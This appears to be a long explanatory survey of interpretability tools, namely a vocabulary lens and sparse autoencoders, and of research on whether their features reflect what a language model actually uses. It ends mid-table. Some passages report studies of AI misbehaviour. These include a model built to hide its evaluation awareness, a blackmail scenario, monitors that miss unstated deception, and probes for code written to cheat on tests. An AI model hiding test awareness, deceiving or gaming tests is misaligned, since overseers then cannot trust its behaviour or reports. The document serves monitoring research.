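Across 14 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging grammaticality and extracting answers from a passage. It fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, trivia, sonnets and multi-step reasoning. Its performance on maths problems dropped less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

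The tasks on which performance held up mostly require choosing or copying an answer, while most of those on which it fell require producing one. The results do not divide neatly into simple and complex tasks. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists recalling simple facts as something that does not involve the J-space, yet performance fell on open-ended trivia. The deletion spares likely next tokens but not words planned for later, so it may have damaged sonnets and translations partly by removing words that the model was about to write.

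Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that, in one theory, is responsible for conscious access in humans, but Anthropic says the findings do not show whether Claude feels anything.

### When the right word is missing

The lens can only show concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. A more abstract concept may have no suitable word. The list also doesn't show how its concepts are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from many different thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts make no sense to them, even in the middle layers.

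In roughly the first third of the network, most readouts are noise. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may be unable to read them so far from the output. An experiment that did not depend on the lens suggests that the model's processing does change at that depth. Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activations changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the network they switched abruptly from one country to the other.

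There is also evidence that poor readouts come partly from the lens itself. Yan and colleagues found that the errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian activations both grow with distance from the output. Wang and Reid studied Ouro, an open model that runs the same 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the final output produced only punctuation during the first three passes, while lenses aimed at the end of each pass produced meaningful concepts from the second pass on. A readout with no meaningful concepts may therefore mean only that the lens was aimed at the wrong target.

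Another reason for auditors not to rely on a word's absence is that a habitual misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space, as Claude's line breaking does.

### Results on open models

Interventions along J-lens directions also work outside Anthropic's models, though not always. Wang and Reid tested them on Ouro and on Huginn, another open model that runs some of its layers repeatedly. The interventions changed what the models said and how they answered, in ways that fitted the concept. Ouro could name a concept that the researchers had injected into its activations, but Huginn never did (0 of 97 trials). On two-step questions, a swap succeeded in only 5 of 90 trials with Huginn. In one of Wang and Reid's ablations, deleting a single direction seemed to have no effect, but deleting ten did.

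On the smaller Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that intervening along the J-lens direction for the target word corrected 11 answers, while intervening along three control directions, one of them random, corrected none. But the paper has only weak evidence that the J-lens reads activations better than the logit lens. In the middle layers, the J-lens found the right word on four prompts where the logit lens missed it, and the reverse never happened. With so few cases, this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.125).

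Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, used J-lens vectors to estimate the uncertainty of three open models' answers. They steered each model with increasing strength until its answer changed. On all five datasets, wrong answers changed with weaker steering than correct ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions, the average strength needed was 0.043 for wrong answers and 0.127 for correct ones. This confirms that J-lens vectors can change answers, but it is a weak test of intermediate reasoning because the steering was applied in the last ten layers, where the vectors largely represent the coming output.

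Detecting what a model leaves unsaid has proved harder. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built to recognise tests without saying so, and tried to predict from J-lens readouts when it would emit a particular marker. The readout taken from Anthropic's work had a median AUC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, barely better than guessing. A readout based on a longer list of words reached 0.717. So even if evaluation awareness influences behaviour through J-lens directions, as it did in the blackmail scenario, a monitor that checks for the wrong words can miss it.

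Natural activations occupy only a small part of the space, but the derivatives also measure the response to changes that would take an activation outside it. In a November 2026 criticism of the lens, *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues separated these off-distribution changes from the rest in three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They expected most of the lens's signal to come from changes within the natural range, but a lens built only from those changes did substantially worse, because in later layers the derivatives largely cancelled when averaged. Much of the lens's success therefore depends on how the model would respond to activations that it never produces on ordinary text.

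Mackey and colleagues think these responses still reflect what the model learned, which would explain why the lens works as well as it does. But the model's ordinary outputs do not fully determine these responses, and the study shows that J-lens readouts can change while the outputs stay nearly the same.

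## Sparse autoencoders and whether they find the model's own features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions from activations alone and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each dictionary entry is a candidate feature, and researchers work out afterwards what it means from the texts on which it is active. An SAE doesn't need labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of, as a probe does, and it isn't limited to concepts that have a word of their own, as a vocabulary lens is.

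Sparse autoencoders rely on the superposition hypothesis. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions out of a very large set, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time might learn that set.

### Training an SAE

An SAE's encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an activation:

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

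In the original design, $f$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which determines when the feature is active, and a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the dictionary direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction when the feature is active. An SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, might have 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time.

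Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

often over hundreds of millions of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second keeps most strengths at zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. Dictionary directions must have length one. Otherwise the SAE could halve every strength and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

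The penalty also makes active features too weak. If an activation contains 5 units of a single feature, the strength that minimises the loss is $5 - \lambda/2$. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes and compares newer variants that control the number of active features in other ways. Suppose that before applying $f$, the encoder computes (5, 3, 0.4, −2) for one activation and (2, 0.3, 0.2, −1) for another. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation, so with $k = 2$ it keeps 5 and 3 from the first and 2 and 0.3 from the second. BatchTopK keeps $k$ values per activation on average, so it keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 3 and 0.4 from the first and 2 from the second. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero. If every threshold is 1, it keeps 5, 3 and 2.

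Researchers usually report how well an SAE reconstructs activations as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVE of 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average activation.

### Labelling the features

Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so language models usually write the labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a typical procedure. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly and asked for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of the model then used the description to classify 50 new texts on which the feature was active and 50 on which it was not. The label's score is the share classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

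A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but, like a probe's accuracy, it does not show that the model uses the feature.

### Compression and computation

The training loss depends only on the activations, not on which directions the later layers use, so an SAE learns whatever directions reconstruct the activations with low loss. The essay *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …* gives a hypothetical example in which a language model has never seen Wikipedia, and a researcher trains an SAE on its activations for texts that include Wikipedia articles. The SAE may well find a feature for Wikipedia's citation format, because that feature helps compress the activations, even though the model never learned the concept.

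The essay's second example is an SAE trained on a model playing strategy games. The SAE might find a feature for strategic deception when the model's deception actually comes from a more general feature for power dynamics. A monitor based on the deception feature would work in those games but could miss deception elsewhere.

The two-number model from earlier shows how compression can hide the feature the model uses. When a statement is true and familiar, the activation is (1, 1). Separate features for truth and familiarity would each have strength 1, for a penalty of 2. A single "true and familiar" feature with the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ would have strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of 1.41. Four such directions, one for each combination of truth and familiarity, rebuild every activation perfectly and always have a lower penalty than separate features. The SAE would therefore have no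 feature for familiarity alone, which is all the model uses. Deleting "true and familiar" would still turn "yes" into "no", which would seem to confirm the label.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found evidence of such merging in real SAEs. They trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein, for example, into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Merging is more likely in large dictionaries, which have room for more combinations. If objects come in three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A large one might learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", because it then needs only one active feature per object instead of two.

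### Feature absorption

A related problem arises when one concept implies another. Every elephant is an animal, so suppose the activation for "cat" contains an animal direction $f_a$, and the activation for "elephant" contains $f_a + f_e$, where $f_a$ and $f_e$ are perpendicular and have length one. If an SAE has one feature for each direction, its penalty is 1 for "cat" and $1 + 1 = 2$ for "elephant".

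If the elephant feature's dictionary direction is instead $(f_a + f_e)/\sqrt{2}$, that feature alone can rebuild "elephant", with strength $\sqrt{2}$. The penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The animal feature then has to stay inactive on "elephant", which the encoder can arrange by taking the dot product of the activation with $f_a - f_e$. This gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "elephant". The SAE still rebuilds both words perfectly, but its "animal" feature now excludes elephants, because the elephant feature has absorbed that part of it.

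Training leads towards this solution gradually. If the elephant feature takes over a share $\delta$ of the animal direction, the penalty for "elephant" is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. TopK and the other variants have a similar incentive, since absorption leaves room for another active feature.

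Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in SAEs trained on real language models. One feature seemed to detect words starting with "s", but was inactive on "short", apparently because a more specific feature was active instead. A feature labelled "deception" could have similar gaps, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal them. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption by requiring small groups of features to rebuild the activation without the rest, so specific features can't fill a general feature's gaps. Training on more data does not seem to help. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations often showed less absorption than SAEs trained on 500 million.

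### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of the features a real language model uses, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They also gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

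When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although their FVE was around 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary direction. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more frequent than others, as in real text. All four designs reached an FVE of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. They found the most frequent features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

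This test may be harder in one respect than recovering features from real activations. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, whereas the Gemma SAE described above has about 160 in 2,304, so the artificial features interfere with each other more. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the features were recoverable, at least when they were equally frequent.

A more realistic benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with hierarchies and correlations. Korznikov and colleagues tested the same designs on it, and TopK again did best. With about 20 active features, the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest dictionary directions was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. Chanin had more success using the benchmark's recommended settings in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The average similarity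 was between 0.56 and 0.79 for almost all of 35 SAEs of five designs, but this average excludes true features that had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

Recovery therefore depends heavily on the design and settings, and good reconstruction does not guarantee it. Korznikov and colleagues found that a TopK SAE and a BatchTopK SAE both had an FVE of about 0.89 on the benchmark, but their average similarities were 0.64 and 0.49, respectively.

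### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE for real activations scores on standard tests if part of it is random. One baseline uses fixed random dictionary directions, and another uses fixed random encoder weights. In a third, called soft-frozen, the dictionary directions start out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. They added this baseline because ordinary training seemed to change the directions very little at first. After 5% of training, one SAE already had an FVE of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most of its directions had barely moved.

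The paper reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for the SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which swaps feature values to change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts about it.

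However, the last two baseline scores come from different SAEs. These are the results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | FVE | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

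No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric. Across two models and several layers and designs, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing, and all 30 on fraction of variance explained (FVE).

The soft-frozen SAE is also only partly random. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, but a decoder direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature. The encoder alone determines when a feature is active, and it trains freely, so the high label score does not come from random activation patterns. The random encoder is a better test of labels. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, though that is still surprisingly many for features with random encoder directions.

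The causal editing result may reflect a weakness in the test. The score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an SAE that changes nothing could score about 0.5. One of the frozen SAEs for Llama 3 8B had an FVE of zero and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

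### What weak benchmarks imply

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. If a test barely separates good SAEs from bad ones, a trained SAE scoring about the same as a random baseline is weak evidence that its features are meaningless.

Chanin's audit of SAEBench, the standard collection of these tests, supports this defence. Two of the SAEBench tests delete features related to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. At some settings, scores on both fell during training, as though the SAEs were getting worse. On artificial data, one of the two tests ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

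Sparse probing was more reliable. Its scores rose with the true quality of the SAEs, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87, but they could not distinguish the better SAEs from each other. On the simplest concepts, using 16 features, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although how closely their directions matched the true ones varied widely. A version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable test in the audit, but it still separated variants of the same design poorly.

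If the tests are weak, as this defence claims, then much of the evidence that SAEs find real features is weak too, because it came from high scores on the same tests.

### SAEs on untrained models

SAE features can get good labels even when the language model is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They scored the labels by fuzzing, which means giving a language model a feature's label and a text with certain words marked, and having it judge whether the feature is active on those words. In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The gap was larger for the smallest models.

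This is probably because a random network still preserves some of the structure of its input. Every occurrence of "dog" starts from the same embedding, so an SAE can find a feature for "dog" that is easy to label. To test this, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, and the label scores fell to near chance.

The features themselves did differ. In trained models, features from later layers were active on a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features from random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues conclude that a good label score is not evidence that the model learned the feature, but given this difference, they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. As with probes and swaps, running the same method on an untrained copy of the model is a useful control.

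### Different runs, different features

If SAEs found a model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoder vectors and once using the dictionary directions. A feature counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them, and two SAEs with 32,000 features on Pythia-160M shared 42%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

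Some unshared features had excellent labels. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but the feature's closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed that information altogether. Others duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured, often in finer detail. The researchers conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and suggest choosing a size to suit the task.

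The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE finds. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on fewer activations with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was nearly as good with 25 or 50 million activations. However, the share of features that matched by the strict standard was 2% at 5 million and only 29% at 50 million. They also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is the point in dispute.

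An SAE's features also depend partly on the activations chosen to train it. Using the same language model, Ghosh and colleagues compared training on unusually varied activations with training on a random sample. The varied activations led to higher label scores in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction.

Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and looked for every feature of one SAE in the others. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, which is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%. Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and compared only dictionary directions, both of which probably raise the number. At a similar level of sparsity, SAEs with the original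 ReLU design were more stable, with 81% of features reappearing almost always, but they reconstructed activations less accurately (an FVE of 0.83 compared with 0.89).

Removing the stable features from the reconstruction also harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly corrects for how rarely unstable features are active. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones responded more often to phrases and grammatical roles. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features was far lower, so stability, unlike label scores, distinguishes trained models from untrained ones.

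An SAE may still have found something in the model even if its features are unstable. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features lay in a two-dimensional plane. Many sets of directions describe the plane equally well, so each SAE learned a different set. The experiment shows that instability can arise this way, but this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

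Finding the same feature in every run doesn't prove that the feature is the model's own. An SAE trained on the two-number model would probably find the same four combinations of truth and familiarity each time, because they compress the activations best, even though the model uses only familiarity.

### Known concepts and unexpected ones

If an SAE isolates the concepts a model works with, a probe on its features should outperform one on raw activations, especially with little training data. Chanin summarises evidence that it does not. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression when examples were scarce, when labels contained errors and when test data differed from training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 on a safety-relevant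 probing task, and announced in their report's title that they were "deprioritising SAE research".

These results remove a practical reason for using SAEs to detect a concept that someone can already label. They do not show that SAE features are artefacts, because an SAE with an FVE of 0.85 loses 15% of the variance, and part of the concept may be in that 15%.

SAEs can find concepts that nobody thought to label, which probes cannot do. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recommend SAEs for this task in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A feature can suggest a hypothesis even if another SAE would not have found it, and even if it merges two of the model's own features. For instance, the Supreme Court feature describes a real pattern in the activations, and a researcher could test whether the model uses it.

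An SAE is much less useful for showing that a concept is absent. On artificial data, most SAE designs missed nearly all the rare features, and deception may well be rare in the ordinary text that SAEs train on. Training several SAEs helps somewhat, because each finds features that the others miss. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the most stable features from many runs into a single SAE, which rebuilt activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. But selecting for stability discards features that appear in only one run, some of which have good labels.

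## Whether sparse autoencoder features affect what the model does

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the features an SAE finds. They split the direction of a truth probe into SAE features, deleted different groups of those features and counted how many of the model's answers changed.

### A truth probe split into features

The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, had to answer "True" or "False" to statements about cities, inventors, translations and other facts, under an instruction to answer incorrectly. The probe, designed by Bürger and colleagues, separated true statements from false ones at layer 20 with an AUC of 0.98. The SAE had 16,384 features for the same layer. If $w$ is the probe's direction, $d_i$ the dictionary direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ the feature's strength, then the probe's score is approximately (leaving out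 a constant)

$$w\cdot h \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and by the model's sensitivity to them. Alignment is the size of $w\cdot d_i$. Sensitivity is the average size of $\partial M/\partial z_i$, where $M$ is the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False", so it measures how much a small change in the feature's strength would change $M$. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but only weakly.

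The researchers then deleted groups of features by subtracting $z_i d_i$ for each feature in the group. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for alignment changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

The difference was smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and deleted them on the other half. There, 28 shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the same number of probe-only features changed 8.5%. The random control is also weak. Most of an SAE's features are inactive on any given token, and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing. Comparisons between groups of 16 features chosen in other ways are more informative:

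| What they deleted | Answers changed (%) | Shift in the probe's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1 | – |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Features the model is most sensitive to | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Random features | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The size of the deletion does not explain these differences. Deleting the most aligned features removed 13.9% of the activation's length, and deleting the shared ones removed only 5.7%.

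Alignment is a poor measure of how much a feature contributes to the probe's score because it ignores how strongly the feature is active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 10 adds 2. To take both into account, the researchers trained a selection procedure to reproduce the probe's score from a few features, without using any information about the model's answers. Only 3 of the 16 features it chose were among the 16 most aligned. Deleting the 16 chosen features changed nearly as many answers as deleting the probe's whole direction.

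So this probe did find a direction that the model uses, but the attempt to identify the important features from the probe's weights alone failed.

### Why the answers changed to "False"

Deleting features connected with truth changed the model's answers to 90 of 800 statements, 86 from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features supply evidence for "True", so deleting them lowers $M$ whether or not the statement is true. Suppose these features add 2 to $M$ and everything else adds −0.5. $M$ is then 1.5, and the model answers "True". After the deletion, $M$ is −0.5 and the model answers "False", even if the statement is true.

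The imbalance also arose partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, which left few "False" answers to change. The model changed 12% of its original "True" answers and 4% of its original "False" answers.

Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Since the model had been told to answer incorrectly, it now followed its instruction slightly better. This is a little odd if the features represent truth. A model told to answer incorrectly should answer "False" because it detects that a statement is true, so if it can no longer detect this, it should answer "False" to true statements less often. The results fit at least as well with features that represent a tendency to answer "True". The experiment shows that the features affect the answer, but it does not establish what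 they represent.

The method also failed on a second probe, which uses Qwen3-8B's activations to detect code written to cheat on tests. The SAE's rebuilt activations kept only 26% of this probe's signal. Deleting 50 features changed 33% of the probe's predictions on rebuilt activations, but only 2% on the original ones. Researchers therefore need to check that the SAE has captured what a probe detects before splitting the probe into SAE features.

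### Features for single words

The truth experiment covers one layer of one model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran a simpler test on many more layers. They looked for features that correspond to a single word. Deleting the feature for "dog", for example, should lower the score the model gives to "dog". As a control, they deleted other features of similar strength from the same SAE.

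Across seven combinations of model and SAE, deleting single-word features lowered their word's logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers. The typical effect was small. Nouns made up about half of the features, and deleting a noun's feature lowered the noun's logit by 0.06 on average. Only 13% of these deletions changed the logit by more than 0.1, and a change of 0.1 alters the word's odds by about 10%. Deleting features for numbers had a larger effect, lowering the logit by 0.52 on average.

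The effect also depended on depth. In Gemma-2-2B, deletions in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in the first quarter. Early deletions disrupted later layers more, partly because more layers follow them.

Cho and colleagues also applied the logit lens right after each deletion to see whether the rest of the activation still pointed to the word. They counted a word as recovered if its rank stayed within twice its earlier value. Recovery rates were 96–98% with LlamaScope SAEs and 62–71% with GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models. A high rate may mean that other features carry the same information, or just that the deleted feature contributed little.

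They conclude that a feature can be necessary in one family of SAEs and redundant in another, even on the same model. But they tested LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other SAEs only on GPT-2 and Gemma, so the largest differences could come from the models. The differences between SAEs on the same model are smaller. On Gemma-2-2B, 71% of words recovered with GemmaScope and 68% with BatchTopK SAEs, while on Gemma-3-1B the figures were 91% and 68%, so the choice of SAE evidently matters on at least one model. The activation function alone does not seem to be the reason. For the same words, deleting features from BatchTopK SAEs had larger effects than deleting them from GemmaScope's JumpReLU SAEs. But when Cho and colleagues changed only the activation function, deleting JumpReLU features had larger effects than deleting TopK ones.

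### Wider dictionaries

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared seven SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B and found that the number of features estimated to affect the output grew more slowly with SAE size than the number of active features. The largest SAE had 64 times as many features as the smallest. It had 15.6 times as many that were active at least occasionally (249,566 versus 15,973), but only 4.35 times as many whose estimated effect exceeded a fixed threshold (1,427 versus 328). Features above the threshold therefore fell from 2.1% to 0.6% of the active features.

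The model may still use the extra features. Sarkar and Deka estimate a feature's effect by multiplying its strength by a gradient and averaging over prompts. Suppose a larger SAE splits an "animal" feature into ten features for particular animals, each active a tenth as often. Each new feature may have just as much effect when active, but its average effect is a tenth as large and can fall below the threshold. The share of features above the threshold would then shrink even if the model used every feature.

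The count also depends on how it is measured. With a threshold ten times lower, it grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active features, and the result failed a robustness criterion that Sarkar and Deka had set in advance. The seven SAEs had similar numbers of features active at a time, but in another set, where this number varied, the count reached 28,801. Most importantly for whether the model uses the features, the estimates agreed well with the effects of swapping activations (a rank correlation of 0.84) but poorly with the effects of deleting features (0.36).

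Replacing the SAE's trained encoder with a random one raised the number of features that passed this test from 328 to 3,040, so a feature can pass without being meaningful. The study is a good reason not to assume that the number of influential features grows in proportion to dictionary size, but we can't use it to determine how many features the model uses.

### Readable features with no effect

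Some features have a clear interpretation, yet changing them does not affect what the model does. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on artificial languages. In one language, arithmetic expressions put each operator before its operands, so the model has to track how many expressions are still needed. An SAE on the first layer's output had a feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed.

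If the model used this feature as a counter, setting it to a high value should make the model stop after one more expression. Menon and colleagues fixed the feature at its maximum, at zero and at the negative of its maximum while the model completed unfinished sequences. The model always added the right number of expressions, whether that was one, two, four or eight. A feature for adjectives, in a model trained on a simple fragment of English, also had no visible effect on the parts of speech in the generated text.

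The SAE's reconstructions retained the information. With the best settings, the arithmetic model still produced valid expressions more than 99% of the time when it ran on them. Other features probably carried the information needed for counting, or the second layer recomputed it. As with the model that had two copies of its familiarity value, changing one feature cannot rule out that the model uses the same information elsewhere.

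Menon and colleagues argue that SAE training should reward causal effects directly. They added a third term to the loss. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the feature strengths at two similar tokens in a sequence, and let $g$ be the rest of the computation, from the features to the logits. For a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the new term penalises the difference

$$g\big(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2\big) - \big[\lambda\, g(z_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(z_2)\big].$$

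Mixing the features of two tokens should therefore mix the model's outputs in the same proportion. After this training, changing the adjective feature had the expected effect on the output, but the text also became much less grammatical.

The new term helped only with adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and it yielded no features in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues think this is because the term favours features with a roughly linear effect on the output. In their grammar, an adjective always allows the same kinds of word to follow it, whereas what can follow a noun depends on the noun's role in the sentence.

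The interpretation of a feature can fail before anyone tests whether the feature affects the output. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that are more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few tokens associated with the feature into text without reasoning. For the remaining features, the researchers used a language model to help write texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. These results are evidence against the label "reasoning", but they don't show that the features are unused, since a feature for particular words can also affect the output.

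### A comparison with labelled features

SAEs did better on a task that researchers already understood. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used the name task, in which GPT-2 Small must give the name that occurs only once. The same researchers had used this task to study the subspace illusion. They first built features from labels. The feature for "the correct name is Mary" is the average activation on sentences where Mary is the correct name, minus the average over all sentences. The overall average plus three such features, one each for the correct name, the repeated name and their order, approximates the activation well.

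These labelled features are the benchmark for the SAEs. To change the correct name from John to Mary, for example, Makelov and colleagues removed one SAE feature from the activation and added another. They checked whether the model made the same prediction as when they swapped in the real activation from the sentence with the new name. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of names and order could otherwise succeed by replacing the whole activation.

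SAEs with the original ReLU design did much worse than the labelled features. TopK SAEs came close to the labelled features, especially when the researchers chose the features that brought the activation nearest to its target, regardless of what those features seemed to mean. An SAE with fixed random directions did significantly worse, although partly random SAEs matched trained ones on a different editing test.

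However, the conditions were favourable. The successful SAEs were trained on activations from this task, and the TopK ones used three active features, the same number as the labelled description. ReLU SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse than those trained on the task, and their reconstructions lost more of the information that GPT-2 needs for it. SAEs can evidently isolate variables that a model uses, but this success may not carry over to SAEs trained on general text, which have to represent many other things.

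### Steering with SAE features

Much of the debate about the practical value of SAEs concerns steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models include a concept in their answers. They used 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. AxBench also measured how well each method detects a concept in text. These are the averages:

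| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
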